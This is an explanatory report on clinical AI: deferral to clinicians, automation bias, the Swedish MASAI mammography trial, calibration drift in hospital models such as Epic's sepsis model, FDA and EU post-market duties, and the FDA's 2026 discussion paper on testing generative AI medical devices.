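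Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe CoDoC, a system that hands some cases to clinicians, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It learns from the AI's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the correct answers in past cases. On records from a British breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them.

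These results come from historical data, in which clinicians had read the normal mix of scans. A clinician working with CoDoC would mainly see the cases it deferred. Clinicians may become more careful or more tired when every case is difficult, and either change would make the system's estimates of their accuracy less reliable.

### What clinicians do with a displayed probability

Showing clinicians an AI system's probabilities can improve their diagnoses, depending on how the probabilities are presented. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 readers diagnosed images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI system's output. When the system displayed a probability for each possible diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve their diagnoses, probably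 because the readers had to choose among several diagnoses and the probability of malignancy does little to separate one benign condition from another.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the probabilities did not. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 helped the radiologists, while uncertain ones made them less accurate. If this result holds more widely, showing a doctor an uncertain score could do harm in the cases where a human check matters most.

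The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. The researchers concluded that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

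Neither experiment isolates the effect of showing clinicians the AI's confidence, because those who saw the probabilities also learned which answer the AI favoured. A cleaner test would give every clinician the same AI answer and show only some of them how confident the AI was.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice test more directly whether clinicians catch an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

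| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they may also have been less rushed, because no patients were waiting.

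Explaining a model's advice does not necessarily stop clinicians from following it when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's advice came with images highlighting what had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

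This result is a problem for the idea behind the American exemption. The clinicians could see part of the basis for the model's advice, but most did not use it to detect the bias. The experiment does not rule out that better explanations would help. The FDA recommends a fuller account of the data and validation studies than a highlighted image provides, and a maker could test whether that account helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

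Similar problems may affect language models. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) is a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and a language model to work together on diagnoses. It suggests that poor collaboration may be a key limit on adopting AI for diagnosis, given how well the models perform alone.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of dividing work between AI and doctors is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. After 19 exclusions, the AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

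In the AI group, software assigned each scan a risk score. Low-risk and intermediate-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader. At that rate, 1,000 scans need about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that includes the trial, reports a similar reduction of 44.2%.

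In an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and the difference was significant.

More detections do not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.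 That is 12% fewer with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The trial met that goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the group without AI. The AI group therefore had about 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have made the groups alike.

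So most of the difference in sensitivity comes from extra detections, not from fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found some of these extra cancers in a later round, and others may have been harmless. Detecting either kind would raise sensitivity, but only finding a dangerous cancer earlier could help a patient. It is encouraging that the gain was in invasive cancers and not in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

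The trial is good evidence for using a score to decide where a second reader is most useful. It is weaker evidence for handing uncertain cases to a clinician, because the software directed scans by their estimated cancer risk, not by how uncertain that estimate was. A radiologist also read every scan, so the trial did not test whether software could safely close cases alone. The AI group had both the new reading arrangement and the decision support, so the results do not separate their effects.

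Evidence from routine screening supports the same conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the scans they read with it may have differed from the others.

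### When a human check helps

A clinician's review is most useful when the clinician has information that the system lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, having the clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, and a doctor who examines a patient may notice something that no image shows. The review adds less if the clinician and the system rely on the same blurred photograph.

Independence also depends on when the clinician sees the AI's answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study of breast screening, radiologists read scans without knowing the AI's results. Scans above a set risk score went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had found anything suspicious. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Wrong advice from the AI could not influence the first reading,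 but it could still influence the meeting. A similar method may work for eye disease. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that using AI as one of two independent readers, with a person settling disagreements, greatly reduced specialists' work with comparable accuracy in some settings.

Clinicians need enough skill to disagree with the system, and a badly designed handover may erode that skill. The European Parliament warned, in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people who work with AI may miss chances to gain experience. If software closes all the easy cases, trainees have fewer normal scans to learn from. This may make them more likely to accept the software's mistakes, since the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions.

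Time and workload may be the easiest conditions to check before a hospital adopts a system. If software defers 15% of 1,000 daily scans to a specialist and each takes three minutes to read, the hospital needs seven and a half hours of specialist time every day. Without that time, the cases wait or someone approves the AI's answer after a glance. The nurses in Google's Thai study were hurried, and an instruction to consider each result carefully would not have given them more time.

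Some critics therefore want to move responsibility away from the individual clinician. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by the researcher Ben Green for institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate the system, and the public would have a say in approving it. A hospital's evaluation could include measuring how often its staff catch the system's errors.

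## How is calibration kept accurate after a device is sold?

Clinicians learn from experience how far to trust a system, and that experience misleads them if the system's probabilities later become less accurate. This calibration drift can happen even if the software stays the same, because patients, equipment and treatments change.

### Why probabilities go out of date

The simplest cause is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose a developer builds a model in a population where 20% of patients have a disease, and the frequency later falls to 5%. Nothing else changes, so ill patients look the same to the model as ill patients did before, and healthy patients look the same as healthy ones did. Bayes' rule then gives the correction:

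new odds for a patient = old odds × (new odds of disease in the population ÷ old odds of disease in the population)

The population odds fell from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, so every patient's odds are multiplied by 0.0526/0.25, or 0.21. A score of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.21, a risk of about 17%. Likewise, a score of 80% should now be 46%, and a score of 20% should be 5%. A clinic that treats patients at a risk of 20% or more would still treat the patient with a score of 50%, although that patient's risk is now below the threshold.

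The model still ranks patients as well as before, so its AUC does not change. Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold also stay the same, so a hospital that tracked only those three figures would see nothing wrong.

Several things usually change at once. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) lists ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of measuring and recording data. In one of its examples, a model trained to find hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex and similar characteristics, and in hospital details such as the type of scanner. The model had apparently relied more on these differences than on the bone, so a new scanner could change its predictions without any change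 in the patients. Predictions can get worse even when measurements become more careful, if the developer fitted the model to careless ones.

Faults in the data supplied to the device have similar effects. The FDA mentions missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. It also mentions changes in who uses the device and how.

### Drift in hospital models over a decade

Van Calster and colleagues summarise two studies that followed models for about ten years. In the first, Davis and colleagues built several models to predict acute kidney injury, using the records of patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but every model, including the logistic regression, random forest and neural network, increasingly overestimated risk. The frequency of kidney injury had fallen from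 7.7% to 6.2%. That fall alone would mean that a patient whose predicted risk of 20% was correct in 2003 would have a true risk of about 16.5% by the end. The patients had also become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

The second study examined EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

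| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

By the end of the study period, EuroSCORE predicted 76 deaths per 1,000 operations, but 28 occurred. Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Actual mortality fell, and the researchers suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on these higher-risk patients. The model's AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. EuroSCORE's developers published a replacement in 2012.

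Both studies used old models and old data, and neither involved modern image analysis. But they are strong evidence that a stable AUC doesn't show that a model is still well calibrated, since the same thing happened with different diseases, countries and types of model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor.

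At the alert threshold used in the study, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). About one in eight alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, and those are the patients an alert is supposed to help.

This was one test at one health system, so it cannot show drift. The model may have been inaccurate in Michigan from the first day. Part of the gap came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical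 Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests of the model ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model had fixed coefficients. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It performed better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

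The sites still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model's scores are unreliable without one.

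All four sites had trained the model locally, and the researchers collected their data straight after installation, so the results are good evidence for starting with local data but do not show how long the benefit lasts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

A prediction can also turn out wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Their doctors treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The model now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital adjusts the model to predict 20% for similar patients, and doctors treat only at 30% or more, the next 100 go untreated and 40 deteriorate.

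Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They assumed that doctors treated more of the patients the model flagged, and that some of the treatments worked. The measured AUC fell steeply, and fell further the more patients the model helped to save, although the model was as good as ever.

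One remedy is to hide the predictions for a random sample of patients, which gives honest figures but may deny those patients good care. Another is to watch whether patients do better overall, but outcomes also depend on the season, on other changes in care and on whether doctors trust the alarm. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. In the example above, suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in total. The observed positive predictive value is 20%. The model prevented 20 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, or 2%, and flagged 10% of patients, so the true value is

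0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40

which is the 40% the model had predicted. The arithmetic is easy, but the 2% is hard to obtain. It requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, free of hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and no hospital can fully test for those. The method has so far worked in simulations. It also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

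The bias can run in the other direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help produce the diagnosis it predicted. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### How a hospital can detect drift

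The basic check compares the number of events the model predicted with the number that occurred. If 1,000 patients a month each have a predicted risk of 10%, the hospital should expect about 100 events. The monthly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots each month's count and flags any that fall outside set limits. With limits three standard deviations from the expected figure, any count from 72 to 128 would pass.

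Such a chart can be slow to detect a change. If the true risk falls to 8%, the average month has 80 events, and only about one month in six would fall below the lower limit, so the hospital could easily wait half a year for an alarm. A cumulative chart, which adds up each month's difference between expected and observed events, is faster. After three months the total shortfall would average 60 events, which is more than three standard deviations of a three-month total (49 events).

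Matching totals do not prove good calibration, so the hospital also needs a calibration curve from time to time.

All these checks have to wait for outcomes. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but nobody can fully check a ten-year prediction of heart disease made in 2026 until 2036. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. For a model of 30-day survival, the hospital could track how well the scores predict five-day survival. But that example uses the AUC, which hardly moved while EuroSCORE's predictions went badly wrong. To detect calibration drift, the hospital would need separate predicted probabilities of death within five days to compare with the actual deaths in that period.

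Changes in the inputs, such as patients' average age, are visible immediately, but they are only a reason to look more closely. A good model may still be accurate for older patients, and better surgery can make predictions wrong without changing any input.

A monitoring plan's effectiveness depends on what triggers action. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with a quarterly calibration review and revalidation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. If the 10% means percentage points, a fall in prevalence from 12% to 3% would not trigger revalidation, even though a predicted risk of 50% that was correct before the fall should now be less than 20%. The AUC might not change at all. The quarterly review should reveal the problem, but the example sets no limit at which poor calibration requires action.

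### Repairing the probabilities

The smallest repair is to change the intercept. In the example where disease frequency fell from 20% to 5%, subtracting 1.56 from the logit of every score corrects the model completely. If the scores have also become too extreme, the hospital or maker can re-estimate both the intercept and the slope. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used it because it suits small data sets.

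Larger repairs re-estimate the weight of each predictor, add new predictors or rebuild the model from scratch. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that rebuilding is not usually the first choice because the developer discards the old data and fits a complex model to a smaller new set, which risks learning chance patterns. This problem can be serious. When Riley and colleagues built a heart-attack model from 500 patients, its predictions were very unstable. Simpler methods may work nearly as well. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison by Siregar and colleagues in which several ways of updating models brought similar improvements.

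An organisation with enough data can recalibrate a model regularly. The VA has used a model of hospital mortality since 2005, at first only for intensive care, and recalibrates it every year, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*. But the VA has data from about 550,000 acute hospital stays a year, and it uses the model to compare hospitals, not to decide how to treat a patient, so the model is easier to recalibrate than a sepsis alarm, whose predictions change the treatment.

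### What US rules require after sale

American law requires makers to manage the risks of their devices through a quality system, and to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Calibration drift rarely looks like one of these reportable events. If a model gives a patient a 50% risk instead of 17% and the patient turns out to be healthy, the doctor sees an ordinary false alarm, and the error shows up only when predicted risks are compared with outcomes across many patients.

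In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA accepts that testing before sale may not fully control the risks from changes in a device's performance. It therefore recommends that makers look for these changes instead of waiting for complaints. A monitoring plan might describe how the maker will collect and analyse data, watch for likely causes of drift, release corrections promptly and tell users what it has found.

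Whether a maker must submit a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require one unless monitoring is already a special control for that type of device. The agency may create such a control in a De Novo decision, and it then applies to later devices of the same type. The agency may also make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, where the requirement is weakest.

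Few makers seem to monitor their devices voluntarily. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-authorised healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after deployment. A maker may monitor its device without having submitted a plan, so the share of devices that are monitored could be higher. Still, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in August 2026, concludes that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that recalibration is rarely funded and even more rarely required.

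The FDA has not settled what counts as good monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures hospitals and makers use, what prompts a closer investigation, how they define a decline in performance, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring. The FDA wanted methods already in use on a large scale, and acknowledged that the usual tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request was for discussion only and proposed no policy.

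### Whether a maker may recalibrate without asking again

A maker that finds drift may need the FDA's permission to correct it, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without the delay of another submission.

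The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* set out the details of these plans in December 2024. The agency reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, with the same three-part structure. The guidance is advisory, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan will probably need a new submission.

Recalibration fits the FDA's description of a suitable change because it is specific and testable, does not change the intended use, and is meant to maintain the device's performance. The agency gives data drift as a possible trigger for retraining, which is a much larger step than adjusting an intercept. Changes may differ between hospitals, and the FDA will consider automatic ones. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for particular sites, and the new labelling explains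 how the model accounts for local prevalence.

The wording of the plan could still prevent a correct repair. In another FDA example, a patient monitor may receive an update that reduces false alarms only if its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the same condition applied to the model for the disease whose prevalence fell from 20% to 5%, recalibration would move patients with old scores between 20% and 54% below the 20% treatment threshold. Some of them have the disease, so sensitivity would fall. If it fell by more than the margin, the plan would block the update even though it made every probability right. A maker that expects to recalibrate would need to include calibration or net benefit among its criteria.

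In a second version of the ventilator example, the maker retrains its model but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, and the FDA treats this as a departure from the plan. The same would apply if the maker of a sepsis model switched from the billing codes specified in its plan to a clinical definition.

The plan allows the maker to carry out the planned changes but does not require it to. The FDA does not count leaving them unmade as a deviation, so a buyer cannot infer from an authorised plan that anyone will recalibrate the device.

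### European duties after sale

The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further than American law by requiring every maker to run a surveillance system that actively gathers data on a device's performance throughout its life. The maker's plan must include suitable indicators and thresholds for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. Makers of devices in the two highest classes must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years. Great Britain has had similar surveillance rules since June 2025. The EU regulation does not name calibration as an indicator, so the maker of a risk model could choose complaints and serious incidents instead, which would reveal little about drift.

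The AI Act will add an AI-specific monitoring duty, which will apply to most medical devices from August 2028. Makers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. They may make this part of the surveillance they already carry out under device law. The instructions for use must also describe any maintenance the system needs, which could include recalibration, and how often it should be done.

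Hospitals will also have to monitor a high-risk system based on the maker's instructions and inform the maker where relevant. If the instructions don't include comparing predicted with observed risks, the Act does not expressly require hospitals to do so. It also does not generally require them to send the maker their patients' outcomes.

The Act has a counterpart to the American change control plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. But a hospital that recalibrated a device on its own initiative could take on the maker's legal duties if the change were substantial.

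### Who can see drift

Makers and hospitals each have only part of the information needed to check calibration. The maker knows how the model works and may receive its scores from many sites, but often never learns what happened to the patients. The hospital has the outcomes, though sometimes not in one place. The FDA points out that drift is harder to notice when a device makes predictions about the future, because the clinician who sees the prediction may not be the one who sees the patient later. Drift is also harder to notice in highly automated devices, because few people look at their results.

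A single hospital may also have too few cases to detect that a model's calibration has changed. Suppose it uses a model on 400 patients a month, each with a predicted risk of 5%, so it expects 20 events. Even if the true risk halves, a control chart with limits at three standard deviations would raise an alarm in only about one month in eight. A maker with data from 100 such hospitals would see about 1,000 events a month instead of the expected 2,000, far below the chart's lower limit.

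However, pooled data can hide local drift. If the model overestimates risk in half the hospitals and underestimates it by the same amount in the other half, the errors cancel out in the maker's total. Local training makes local drift harder to detect, because hospitals that trained the second Epic model on their own records now have different versions of it. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system check the model's performance for itself.

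The maker and the hospital also have to agree on what counts as a case. Epic and the Michigan researchers reached different conclusions about the same model, partly because they defined sepsis differently. A maker and a hospital using different definitions could exchange data every month and still disagree about whether the model had drifted.

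## How would the FDA test uncertainty in generative AI devices?

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices, such as chatbots that advise patients about their symptoms. One of its ideas is to test whether these devices express doubt when they should. They are harder to score than a sepsis model, which gives a number, or a retinal device, which gives one of two results. A generative device writes a new answer to every message, often with no stated probability and no single correct answer to compare it with, and it may answer the same question differently the next day.

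### The standing of the paper

In the paper, the FDA asks 26 questions and sets no policy. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and should not be read as a statement of the evidence it will expect in future submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. In its press release, the FDA gave the public until 19 October to comment.

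Formal policy could take months or several years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. The process could be quicker this time because draft guidance on generative AI is already among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In early November, after the comment period had closed, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as something the agency planned to develop.

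Until then, makers will look to individual decisions, and there are very few. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had authorised any generative AI device. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, but this is not an authorisation. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, disagrees that there have been no authorisations. It cites a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model holds the conversation and a fixed protocol operates behind it. The disagreement may be about whether such a product counts as a generative AI device.

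### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, without recommending anything. At the next level, it gives information that directs someone towards an action. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts with no supervision. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

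Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples of risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the device only gives information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

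The wording of an answer matters less than its effect. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. A conversation that starts with general information can also turn into instructions, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output may be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. Even a device that only reports a measurement can be high risk if its user cannot tell whether the measurement is right.

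*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard method for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects whether anybody catches an error before it reaches the patient but doesn't indicate how often the device makes errors. Two symptom checkers could have the same position on the grid and very different error rates, which only testing would reveal.

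Covington notes that the paper also does not explain which functions count as medical devices, how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA models its approach to testing on the way medicine assesses doctors. A maker can't test every message a patient might type, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every case they might meet. The maker would instead test a sample of skills, a stage that Digital Health Insights likens to a board exam, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper calls the first stage benchmarking and lists ten elements, from which a maker would choose based on the device's intended use and risk.

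| Element | What a test might examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device directs a patient to urgent care, and whether it does so too often |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, and whether the device refuses questions it should answer |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
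| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and whether the device settles on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Clarity, empathy, and wording that encourages over-reliance |
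| R.1 Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| A.1 Agentic skills | For devices that plan and carry out tasks: safe planning, noticing tool errors, and human approval before irreversible steps |

### False confidence

Element S.3 treats false confidence as a safety failure. This would be a significant change from the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which lets makers decide whether their devices report confidence at all. A device that answered every question in the same confident tone could satisfy the draft guidance but would do badly on S.3.

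Ordinary accuracy scores can reward confident guessing. Suppose two devices each answer 900 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and neither has a reliable answer to the other 100. Device A guesses confidently at all 100 and gets 30 right. Device B expresses uncertainty and refers the user to a clinician. A's accuracy is 93% and B's is 90%, so A ranks higher, even though it gave 70 wrong answers with full confidence and B gave none.

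A score for false confidence alone would have the opposite fault, because a device that deferred every question would get a perfect result. S.2 partly addresses this by counting excessive refusal as a failure. A buyer would need to know the coverage as well as the error rate, as with devices that reject photographs.

Calibration is harder to measure in text than in a risk score. "This is probably a viral infection" contains no percentage to compare with observed frequencies. Testers could ask the device for a percentage, though that figure may be unreliable, or ask experts to judge how much confidence the wording conveys. They would then need to decide how much false confidence is acceptable. Lenz criticises the paper for not discussing how makers should derive such pass marks. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods.

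### Sending too many or too few patients to emergency care

Under S.1, a device can fail by missing an emergency or by raising too many alarms. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), too little escalation may delay needed care, and too much may cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety, strain services and reduce trust over time.

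Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to a chatbot and 20 need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody but causes 980 unnecessary visits. Another sends 100 people, including 19 of the 20 emergencies, so it misses one person and causes 81 unnecessary visits. Sending everyone is the better policy only if one missed emergency is worse than 899 unnecessary visits. Many people may think it is, at least for a heart attack, so a test that penalises both errors still needs a clinical judgement about how much weight to give each. Testers would have to state that weight to calculate net benefit.

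S.1 also covers how long a device takes to escalate as a patient's story develops, and whether it reassures people too readily. A test of single questions would miss both. If a patient mentions a tight chest in the first message and a numb arm in the sixth, the device should change its advice then.

### Repeated runs and rewording

A generative model can answer the same question differently each time, so a score from one run per question can be misleading. Suppose device A is always right on 90 of 100 test cases and always wrong on the other 10, while device B has a 90% chance of being right each time it runs on any given case. Both score about 90% in a single run. If each case is run five times, A is right all five times on 90 cases, but B on only about 59.

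The two devices need different remedies. If B ran five times on each case and gave its most common answer, it would be right about 99% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent and that each case has one right answer. Running A five times would not change its answers, and R.1 would not detect A's 10 consistent errors.

R.1 also covers rewording and the order in which a patient gives information. If "pressure in my chest" leads to urgent advice and "my chest feels tight" does not, a patient's safety depends on how they describe the symptom.

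These ideas predate the paper. In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended that the evidence makers provide before sale include repeatability, reproducibility, uncertainty estimates and hallucination rates (how often a device makes things up). The committee also expected makers to struggle to provide this evidence if they had built their device on another company's model.

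### Who marks the answers

The FDA's *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) weighs how rigorous and practical three kinds of evaluation are: benchmarks, human evaluation, and evaluation by another model. It mentions contamination and saturation as problems with benchmarks. Contamination means that test questions have ended up in a model's training data, and a benchmark isn't useful if the device has already learned the answers. Saturation means that most models score so highly that the test no longer separates them.

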